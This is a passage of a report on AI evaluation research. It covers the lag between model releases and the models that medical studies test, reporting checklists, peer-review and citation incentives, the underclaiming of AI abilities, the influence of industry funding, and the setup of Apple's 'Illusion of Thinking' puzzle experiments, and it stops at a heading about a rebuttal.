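*Frontier Lag* mentions cost, limited access and slow publication as possible reasons why researchers test older models, but does not measure how much each contributes. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, tried to separate the effect of slow research from the effect of model choice.

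One study examined 11,628 records of medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. For papers that named a model in the title or abstract, it measured the time from the model's release to the paper's publication, so the lag includes the publication delay. The average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) to eighteen (6.08 quarters). Some increase was inevitable, because a model that gets no further updates grows older each month. But if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters, so their move to newer models prevented much of the increase.

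Randomised trials, the most rigorous type of medical study, were especially far behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. About 62% of trials used a model family that its developer no longer updated, such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are behind mainly because of the models researchers choose, and less because trials take a long time.

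Their method makes this conclusion less certain. If a paper listed GPT-4, they assumed it had used the newest GPT-4 release available at publication. A two-year trial that started with the original GPT-4 would therefore appear almost up to date, while an equally long trial that started with GPT-3.5 when it was current would count as using a discontinued family. Slow research alone could produce both findings. The comparison also included only 22 trials of families that were still receiving updates.

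### Better reporting and money for access

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the model, the date of the test, the settings, the prompts and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. They would have journals reject papers without review if they fail any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper's claims concern the frontier or a cheaper class of model, in keeping with the model it tested
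- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that feature

Authors could usually provide this in about two sentences. The main weakness is that the three items do not include the test date. They should, because without it nobody can calculate how far behind the frontier a model was when researchers tested it. A separate specification of the checklist, with a template for journals, makes omitting the version and date grounds for rejection, and its authors have not yet reconciled the two rules. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, for behavioural science, lists the date of access and the exact prompts among its core items.

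A checklist also needs enforcement. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials, already includes an item for the algorithm's version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found enough detail to identify the model in only half of the randomised trials that named one. They looked only at titles and abstracts, so the full papers may contain some of the missing details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 96.9% reported the model version but only 49.1% reported the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Researchers seem to report the easy items and omit others that affect the result.

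If researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools and describe the test accurately, readers learn what that model can do and can avoid applying the result to all AI. But finding out what the best models can do still requires testing those models.

To make such tests possible, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access to models. They warn that without this support, a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry might do most of the testing of frontier models. They have not estimated how much the money would reduce the lag. It would probably help most with agent benchmarks, where a single study can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and less with short-question tests that researchers can already afford. Developers could provide free access, but researchers would then depend on the goodwill of the companies whose products they test.

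Public programmes give researchers some computing resources. The pilot of the American National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to establish a centre to run a permanent version. But such schemes may not reach the groups that need them most. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on earlier national resources between 2014 and 2023.

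Researchers can also make tests cheaper. Shi and colleagues propose stopping an agent's run as soon as its success or failure becomes predictable. Their method cut 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks and changed agents' measured success rates by only one to two percentage points on average. This saving is useful, but most tests that cost thousands of dollars would still cost thousands.

For trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designs that treat the model as a replaceable part, so that the findings can outlast a particular release. Researchers running a simpler study, such as a 500-question test, could also rerun it on the best public model while they revise the paper for publication, and report both results with their dates. The rerun would often cost less than a few hundred dollars.

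## What peer review, citations and the press reward

Academic careers depend on accepted papers, citations and, to a lesser extent, press coverage. Reviewers tend to favour new methods that beat earlier scores, so a researcher whose method brought no improvement may never write it up. This makes AI look more successful than it is. But a failure in a well-known AI system can be easy to find, may attract attention, and gives the researcher a problem to solve in the same paper. Reports of such failures can make AI look weaker than it is.

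### What reviewers ask for

Much of the evidence comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, even for papers it rejects. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers praised highly rated papers for novelty and sound methods, and faulted low-rated ones for their writing, experiments and methods. This correlation doesn't show that these qualities determined the ratings, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper for any reason can find weaknesses to list.

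*AppliedScientist* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of why 500 ICLR papers were rejected, based on an AI model's sorting of the criticisms. The model attributed 48% of the rejections to execution (missing comparisons, weak evidence, unclear writing), 35% to a lack of novelty or significance, and 17% to both, so novelty or significance mattered in about half. In a separate experiment, an AI system revised papers in response to an AI reviewer. Extra experiments and clearer writing resolved many objections but rarely changed the verdict on novelty. If human reviewers behave the same way, researchers with a null result may struggle to overcome a novelty objection, because more evidence makes the result more certain but not more novel.

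Reviewers have also been asking for more evidence. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), requests for more experiments rose between ICLR reviews for 2020–2022 and those for the 2027 conference, while complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms to 10%. Some of these requests are probably unfair. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) labelled 500 passages from reviews of language-technology papers for shortcuts that reviewers use to dismiss work. The most frequent was demanding extra experiments without justification, and unsupported complaints about novelty were also common. Another was dismissing results as unsurprising, which could hurt null results directly.

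These counts do not show how often reviewers take shortcuts, because GPT-4 selected the passages for looking like shortcuts. The labels are also uncertain, since annotators who had not helped write the guidelines reached an agreement of only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of these studies compares a null result with an equally careful positive one. A randomised experiment could give reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the method worked. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) used a similar design to study how knowing about a previous rejection affects reviewers. In it, 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers, and those who learned that a paper had been rejected elsewhere tended to underrate it, especially its quality.

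Psychology has better evidence on null results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The odds of a positive result were therefore about 30 times higher in the ordinary papers (0.96/0.04 divided by 0.44/0.56). If both groups of researchers were equally often right, a/b in the earlier formula for selective publication would also be about 30. The true value of a/b is probably lower, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and because flexible analysis can turn a null result into a positive one before anyone decides whether to publish it.

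The same paper also cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims (about 60 of 76) relied on weak baselines, meaning that the comparison with the older method was unfair. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning almost always wins. This is good evidence of overclaiming in research papers, though only for one subfield.

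Rejection can hide results as effectively as a company's refusal to publish. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71% of papers rejected by ICLR disappear from the scholarly record. Some of those papers were surely poor, and the figure does not show how many reported null results.

### Old failures cited as current

A weak baseline makes the new method look better by making the old one look worse. When the old method is also an AI system, the same paper can overclaim about the new system and underclaim about the old one. Bowman collected examples of underclaiming in language technology research and described four ways it arises.

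One misleading practice is to cite an old failure as if it described current systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool many of the best models, but not people, by adding a distracting sentence to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Bowman gives later F1 scores on the same tests. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and 100 is a perfect match.

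| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Within two years, the gap to a perfect score had halved on both altered sets. Yet Linzen's award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", without saying which systems had failed. Bowman is right that this misleads readers about the size of the problem. Still, the alterations lowered XLNet's score on the first set by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet, so Linzen's broader point that unfamiliar cases caused trouble was still true.

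Researchers also kept analysing old models when newer ones were available. Bowman sampled ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could usually have run the same analysis on DeBERTa, so they had little practical reason to leave it out. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers can use an older model to check whether they can reproduce a known effect. Ten papers are a small sample, and a similar check of a conference later that year found a lag of two years instead of nearly three.

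A third type of underclaiming treats a philosophical argument as a claim about performance. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text, and so only on the form of language, cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing if meaning is a relationship between language and something outside it. But on that definition even a flawless translation program might work without meaning, so the argument does not predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. It also leaves open what a model can learn if its training includes images or human labels. Other researchers nevertheless cited it as if it had identified a defect in particular models. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for example, used it to motivate a new training technique, although their models also learned from text alone and the argument therefore still applied to them.

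The last type involves tests built from a model's own mistakes. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, and people try 10,000 questions and keep only the 100 it gets wrong, the model scores 0% on the resulting test. A much weaker model would also score 0% on a test built from its own mistakes, so the score doesn't measure either model's ability. Similar models will probably do badly on the same questions. Someone could even build a test on which a competent person scores zero, because careful people disagree about some answers. Such tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman found papers that cited low scores on them as evidence that language models ignore negation or cannot reason about numbers, without explaining how the questions had been chosen.

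Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposes no such rule for successes. He argues that developers rerun successful tests on each new model, but nobody has the same reason to rerun the failures. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions did not test older models than papers with positive ones. This need not conflict with Bowman's argument, because they measured a model's age when it was tested, while he is mainly concerned with what happens to the result afterwards.

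Bowman's four cases show that the practice existed among respected researchers, but he selected most of the examples to illustrate the problem, so they are not evidence of how common it was.

### Hype or habit

Bowman suggested that researchers were overcorrecting for hype. He wrote that some may also play down AI's abilities on purpose, hoping to discourage harmful uses. He warned that this can backfire, because a company that sees a system working well will stop trusting researchers who insist it does not, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about harm.

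When Bowman shared a draft online, one reader agreed with his criticisms of particular papers but not with his explanation that researchers underclaim to counter hype. The reader replied that academics underclaim in many fields, including fields with no hype to counter, because they want to present a solution to a flaw in earlier systems or because they carelessly copy an outdated description from someone else's paper. One of the papers Bowman had criticised cited Jia and Liang's result as a problem that its own new method would address. An author who wanted to lower expectations of AI would be unlikely to announce a better system in the same paper. Another reader said that the worse existing systems look, the larger the improvement appears. Bowman largely agreed, and conceded that his account of some authors' motives had been too charitable.

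The reply explains why Jang and Lukasiewicz used the argument about meaning, since they were introducing their own technique. It is less convincing for a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who had no rival model to promote. They cited results on specially filtered test data to argue that language models do not really understand language. So each explanation is probably right for some papers.

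An author who exaggerates an old system's weakness to promote a new one is too pessimistic about the old system and too optimistic about the new one, so a reader of the whole paper may come away with too high an opinion of AI. The exaggerated weakness is more misleading when someone later cites it and leaves out the solution.

### What the count of limitation papers includes

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, identified 14,648 papers on the subject from January 2022 to March 2025. By early 2025, such papers made up over 30% of all papers on language models. This count is not limited to papers that find that AI fails.

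Kostikova and colleagues collected almost 250,000 papers, used keywords to narrow them to about 64,000, and had a language model rate how much each abstract discussed limitations.

| Rating | What the abstract does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention language models | 12,277 |
| 1 | Mentions them but not their limitations | 12,430 |
| 2 | Briefly mentions a limitation, for example to justify a new method | 24,721 |
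| 3 | Discusses one or two limitations, but not as the main focus | 7,331 |
| 4 | Discusses several limitations as a major focus | 6,758 |
| 5 | Deals entirely with limitations | 559 |

The 14,648 papers are those rated 3, 4 or 5. Excluding the largest group, those rated 2, removes many papers that name a flaw only to introduce a solution. But half of the 14,648 are rated 3, so limitations were not their main subject, and some of them may also be mainly about a new method. Only the 7,317 papers rated 4 or 5 treated limitations as a major focus. They make up 14% of the papers about language models over the whole period. Including those rated 3 raises the share to 28%.

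Many of the limitations are also not failures to do a task. In one grouping of the preprints, social bias accounted for 16.8% and security risks for 15.9%, ahead of reasoning at 10.9%. A model that gives biased answers or helps a criminal has a serious flaw but may still be very capable. The human annotators and the language model both gave a 4 to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Its main negative finding is that methods for detecting what a model believes do not work reliably, which is a limitation of the researchers' tools more than of the model.

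The language model's ratings are reasonably good. They agreed with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings agreed with each other (0.74 against 0.75, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones), though they tended to overestimate how much an abstract discussed limitations. The survey did not count papers that report successes, so it cannot show whether the literature leans towards bad news. The 24,721 papers that Kostikova and colleagues left out may be its most useful evidence about academic incentives. These papers, almost half of all those about language models, mention a limitation only briefly, as one would expect if authors commonly use a flaw to introduce their own work.

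### Citations and press coverage

Corrections do not reliably change what researchers cite. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper calling for a new way to correct published research, gives the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers. Other papers have cited it nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper has 2% as many citations as the paper. That comparison proves little on its own, because most papers have far fewer citations than a famous one.

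Claims that AI will fail can win prestige too. *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, published a paper by Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", the idea that AI models will degrade rapidly as they train on text from earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the original experiments trained each new model only on the output of the previous one. When later researchers mixed that output with human data, as a developer would, the models degraded little or not at all. Some of the objectors had written these rebuttals, so they were not neutral judges. Their criticism concerns how realistic the experiments were and does not show that the results were wrong under the stated conditions.

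Evidence about the press is mostly anecdotal. Bowman thinks the worst hype comes from company publicity and the media, and cites a Huffington Post headline from 2017 which announced that Facebook had shut down an AI robot because it had invented a language. Reporters can write a story about a machine that seems alarmingly clever or one that fails embarrassingly. A careful finding that a new training method made no difference is much harder to report as news, so press coverage probably adds to the neglect of null results, whether it emphasizes AI's abilities or its failures.

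### Places to publish failures and corrections

Researchers have complained about these incentives for years. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) advised reviewers to ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" Suppose one team combines three ideas and reports an improvement, while another tests each idea and finds that only one helps. The second team's paper is more informative but looks less impressive because it contains one simple idea and two negative results.

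NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now lets authors label a submission "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026). Under its 2026 reviewing guidelines, the finding must contradict a popular belief, change how people understand an important question, and rest on more than an experiment that did not turn out as hoped. A sound null result that surprises nobody therefore does not qualify. Authors do not have to offer a solution, which weakens the incentive to attach a new method to every flaw.

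The standard may favour the kind of failure that already attracts attention. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results, considers the objection that journals and conferences would mostly choose those that suit popular narratives. It answers that positive results already have this problem and that publishing negative ones would not make it worse. That is a reasonable defence of publishing them, but readers would still see a selected set of both failures and successes.

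Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published work. Conferences generally cannot force authors to withdraw a flawed paper, and they have no standard way to attach a correction. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks either side. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but he never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field would not value one. Under the proposal, reviewers would judge critiques by their rigour and importance, and the review would involve the criticised paper's authors.

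The proposal has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Its evidence comes partly from anecdotes and personal experience. Conferences already accept some critical papers, and one that questioned years of claimed progress in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) won an award in 2021. A special track might encourage personal attacks or publish refutations that are themselves wrong. In one case the proposal describes, critics of a defence against manipulated images found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

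NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers but did not adopt it in that form, and its list of calls for 2026 contains no refutations track. Instead, the conference gave official status to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026* (2026), acknowledged that such work is "not easily rewarded" by the usual standard of novelty and said that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

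The new track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes it as an experiment and limits it to claims published since 2025. A separate journal must accept each paper first, and the papers do not appear in the conference's proceedings. The track still accepts strong criticism. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including "Min-p, Max Exaggeration", which Schaeffer and colleagues had released as an example of what a refutations track might publish. It disputes the benefits of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word that had been presented in a prestigious talk at ICLR in 2025. The critique won one of the track's Outstanding Paper Awards.

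Judging by their titles, most of the 16 papers re-examine methods that other researchers had presented as useful, and none retests a well-known claim that language models cannot do something, so the track mainly corrects overclaiming. Its date limit also excludes failures from several years earlier, which Bowman saw researchers citing as current.

AI may greatly reduce the work such checks require. The track's Best Paper, *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, used AI agents to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code. The agents reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code they could obtain, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Researchers checked 120 of the reports and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial. Many of the discrepancies were missing code, so 609 is not a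 count of false results.

That summer, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to use coding agents to check papers from another major conference, and offered the first 750 volunteers $20 each in computing credit. Volunteers could use the same approach to test new models on tasks that older models failed, but this project covered only that conference's 2026 papers.

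## Industry money in academic research

Companies that build AI also fund much of the university research on it. If that funding makes findings more favourable to AI, academic papers are a less independent check on company claims than they appear. But the money may only change which subjects researchers study, or it may go to researchers whose work already suited the company.

### How company support reaches universities

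Industry money most directly reaches academics who hold a second post at a company or do paid consulting. Companies also give grants and computing credits, and they sponsor conferences. Early access to a model can let a researcher publish results that few others could obtain. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) adds the prospect of a job to this list and warns that sponsors can influence a conference's agenda.

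Counts of company ties are probably too low, because some of this support is hard to trace. A second post at a company is usually listed beneath the author's name, but a grant appears in the acknowledgements only if the author mentions it. Free computing time and model access may not be mentioned at all. Sponsorship money goes to a conference's organisers, so comparing the papers at that conference cannot reveal its influence.

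### How many papers have company ties

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. In 27.65% of the papers, at least one author had a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

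Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as having a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. This includes the 1,574 papers written entirely by company staff, but the other 90% of company-affiliated papers also had authors from outside industry. The figure of one paper in three therefore mainly measures collaboration and does not show whether the findings favoured anyone.

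Hagendorff and Meding found the same trend earlier, in 10,772 papers from three machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. Even of the purely academic papers, 15% to 20% mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Only three papers in the whole sample contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts, but Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main NLP association still had no such requirement for its conferences.

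### Citations and choice of subject

Company-funded papers attract more attention than others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 to identify their funders.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | Share "highly cited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
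| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Other funding only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The shares in the last column are hard to compare. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h of the group's papers from the five years have at least h citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893. The method also favours small groups, because the h5-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. The medians avoid both problems, and the median for industry-funded papers is still about twice the median for papers with other funding.

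Citations measure attention, not whether a result is correct or suits the funder. Companies can gain citations by releasing tools that other researchers have to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and by hiring academics who are already well known. The type of funding had a correlation of only 0.133 with citations, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between papers (0.133 squared).

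Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more often than average. But by the same measure, papers with other funding and papers with no funding were even more insular.

There is some evidence that papers with industry funding or company authors cover different subjects from other papers. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading NLP conference, for *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*. Eleven of the 50 academic papers analysed existing methods, compared with five of the 44 papers with a company author. Two of the academic papers introduced a new pre-trained model (a model already trained on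 general data), compared with five of the papers with a company author. These numbers are small and do not show that a company caused anyone to change subject.

Academics also depend on companies for the models they study. In the same sample, 87 of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. An academic with no company funding may still spend years studying a company's product.

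### The sponsorship effect in medicine

In medicine, researchers have measured whether industry funding goes with more favourable findings. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical studies, drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. According to Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review found that industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of other trials reached a favourable conclusion, for example, about 80% of industry-funded trials would.

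The review found no significant difference in the results on harms. By the usual standards, the industry-funded trials were conducted just as well as the others, and they were better at concealing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only the quality of the methods would therefore have missed the difference.

Sismondo concludes that industry funding biases trials. Companies might also choose to test treatments that are more likely to work, which would explain some of the gap between industry-funded trials and others without bias. But companies have many ways to influence a result, such as choosing a convenient dose, comparing against a weak treatment, or leaving poor results unpublished. Sismondo stresses that companies and their contractors usually design, run and write up the trials the companies pay for. The effect may therefore come more from control over the trials than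 from money. A grant to an academic who designs and publishes her own study might have much less influence.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives some support to this explanation. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The study had no comparison group without industry money.

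Industry-sponsored studies sometimes report smaller effects than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and reports larger benefits in those without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows why a test should examine the data and the conclusions separately.

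### Why the same test is difficult in AI

Medical researchers could make these comparisons because most trial reports list their funders and trials of similar drugs measure similar outcomes. They can also find trials that never appeared in a journal by checking public registries and company filings to regulators. In AI, funding disclosure is inconsistent, researchers rarely have to register a test in advance, and papers use different models, tasks and scoring methods.

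It is also less clear in AI research than in drug research which results favour a funder. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company might benefit from a paper that exposes a rival's weakness or shows that its own model is dangerous.

Another difficulty is that AI researchers almost always report success. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used an older set of 400 hand-labelled conference papers, 377 of which reported a positive outcome. If academics report success 94% of the time, industry-funded papers could be at most 1.06 times as likely to do so (1 divided by 0.94). The measure used in medicine could therefore hardly detect a bias in AI papers.

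### The closest tests so far

One way around this problem is to compare the size of the reported improvements, as Aitken and colleagues did for their EMNLP sample. The 50 academic papers contained 36 claims to have beaten the best earlier result, some of them only under restricted conditions, and the 44 industry papers contained 33. The average industry gain was more than twice the academic one as a percentage of the earlier score, but industry had no advantage in absolute points.

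The two measures differ because a five-point gain is an increase of 100% from a score of 5 but only 6% from a score of 80. Industry researchers may simply have worked more often on tasks where earlier scores were low. The weakest claim to a record came from an academic paper, whose scores were on average 18.8% worse than the earlier best. The sample therefore gives no clear sign that company researchers exaggerate more, but nobody repeated the experiments to check whether the gains were real.

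Coakley and colleagues compared how well academic and company-affiliated papers document the research behind them. They used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items, such as code, data and hardware details, and compared the two groups for each item, conference and year. Industry was ahead in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academia in 177, with one tie. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Academia led in the early years, and industry has led more often since 2018.

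Academics still shared their code more often in most of these comparisons. In the EMNLP sample, 94% of academic papers and 75% of industry papers had public code. Good documentation makes a result easier to check, but the result can still be wrong.

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162. He then tested whether 26 features of the papers were related to success. The authors' employer was not one of those features, and others cannot easily add it because he released his data without identifying the papers. He failed to reproduce any of the 10 papers that required a computing cluster. Companies can more easily afford clusters, but universities have them too, so this does not show that industry papers are less reliable. Raff worked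 for both a consulting company and a university.

Medical imaging allows a more direct comparison, because studies of diagnostic software report the same few measures. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* combines studies of AI that looks for broken bones. In four industry-funded studies, the software detected 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 studies without industry funding. But it correctly ruled out a fracture in 86% of cases without one, compared with 90% in the other studies. A more cautious setting, which catches more fractures but raises more false alarms, would produce this pattern. The margins of error also overlap, so these studies show no clear advantage for the funders' products.

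We found no study that settles whether funding or affiliation predicts favourable AI results, or whether industry findings replicate less often. One may exist, but the available evidence doesn't show whether AI research has a bias like the one in medicine.

### The case for concern and the case for collaboration

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue that company money can bias a field without changing any researcher's findings. A company can fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work.

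Suppose that 100 researchers each publish one study. Half use a method that gives favourable results 80% of the time, and half use one that gives them 40% of the time, so 60 of the 100 studies are favourable. If a company's grants let researchers in the first half each publish two studies, the favourable share rises from 60% to 67% (100 of 150). Funded papers would be favourable more often than unfunded ones, even though no researcher had changed a result to please the company.

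Bak-Coleman and colleagues also worry about control over access. In one collaboration to study social media, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the academics had to choose team members who had worked with the company before. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

Disclosure may also be incomplete. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The comparison is rough because some recipients may have published nothing from the funded work, while others may have published several papers.

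Most of their examples concern social media, where only the company holds the data on its users. AI companies have similar control over tests of their internal models, but much less over tests of released ones.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end collaboration between industry and academia, because it gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps turn their ideas into products. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that professors with industry funding published more than those without it. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers covered two popular subjects about two years before academic papers did, and that both groups of papers discussed social concerns such as privacy and fairness about equally often.

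Company support could also make claims about AI's limits more accurate. An academic with early access and a computing grant does not have to test an old model with a weak scaffold. The same support could make researchers less likely to understate what AI can do and more likely to overstate it. A study that only counted favourable findings could not separate these two effects.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they take a company job. This would help separate the effect of the job from differences between the people who take one and those who don't, although a new job may also bring a new subject and better equipment. Bosten and Kleinberg also want authors to declare conflicts of interest when they submit a paper, perhaps by ticking a box. However, Hagendorff and Meding cite research by Cain and colleagues showing that readers may trust an expert more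 after a disclosure, and that experts who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to exaggerate.

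## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper and its replications

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published one of the year's most widely discussed claims about the limits of AI. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that leading reasoning models failed completely on simple puzzles above a certain size. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. A critic published a rebuttal within days, and other researchers later repeated parts of the experiment, some on newer models.

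### The June 2025 experiment

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to see what happens when a problem grows but its rules stay the same. Ordinary mathematics tests don't allow this, and models may have seen the answers in training. They used four puzzles instead:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of N disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.
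- **Checker Jumping:** swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Apple's researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning feature, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the moves one by one and counted the whole answer as wrong if any move was illegal.

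On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds of model scored zero beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time, but models began to struggle at about eight disks (255 moves).

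As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning, but near the point of collapse their reasoning unexpectedly got shorter, even though they were far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini. The researchers also put the full solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Following an algorithm should be easier than devising one, so this suggested that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, not only planning them.

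The number of moves a puzzle required did not predict failure across puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

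### A rebuttal written mostly by Claude

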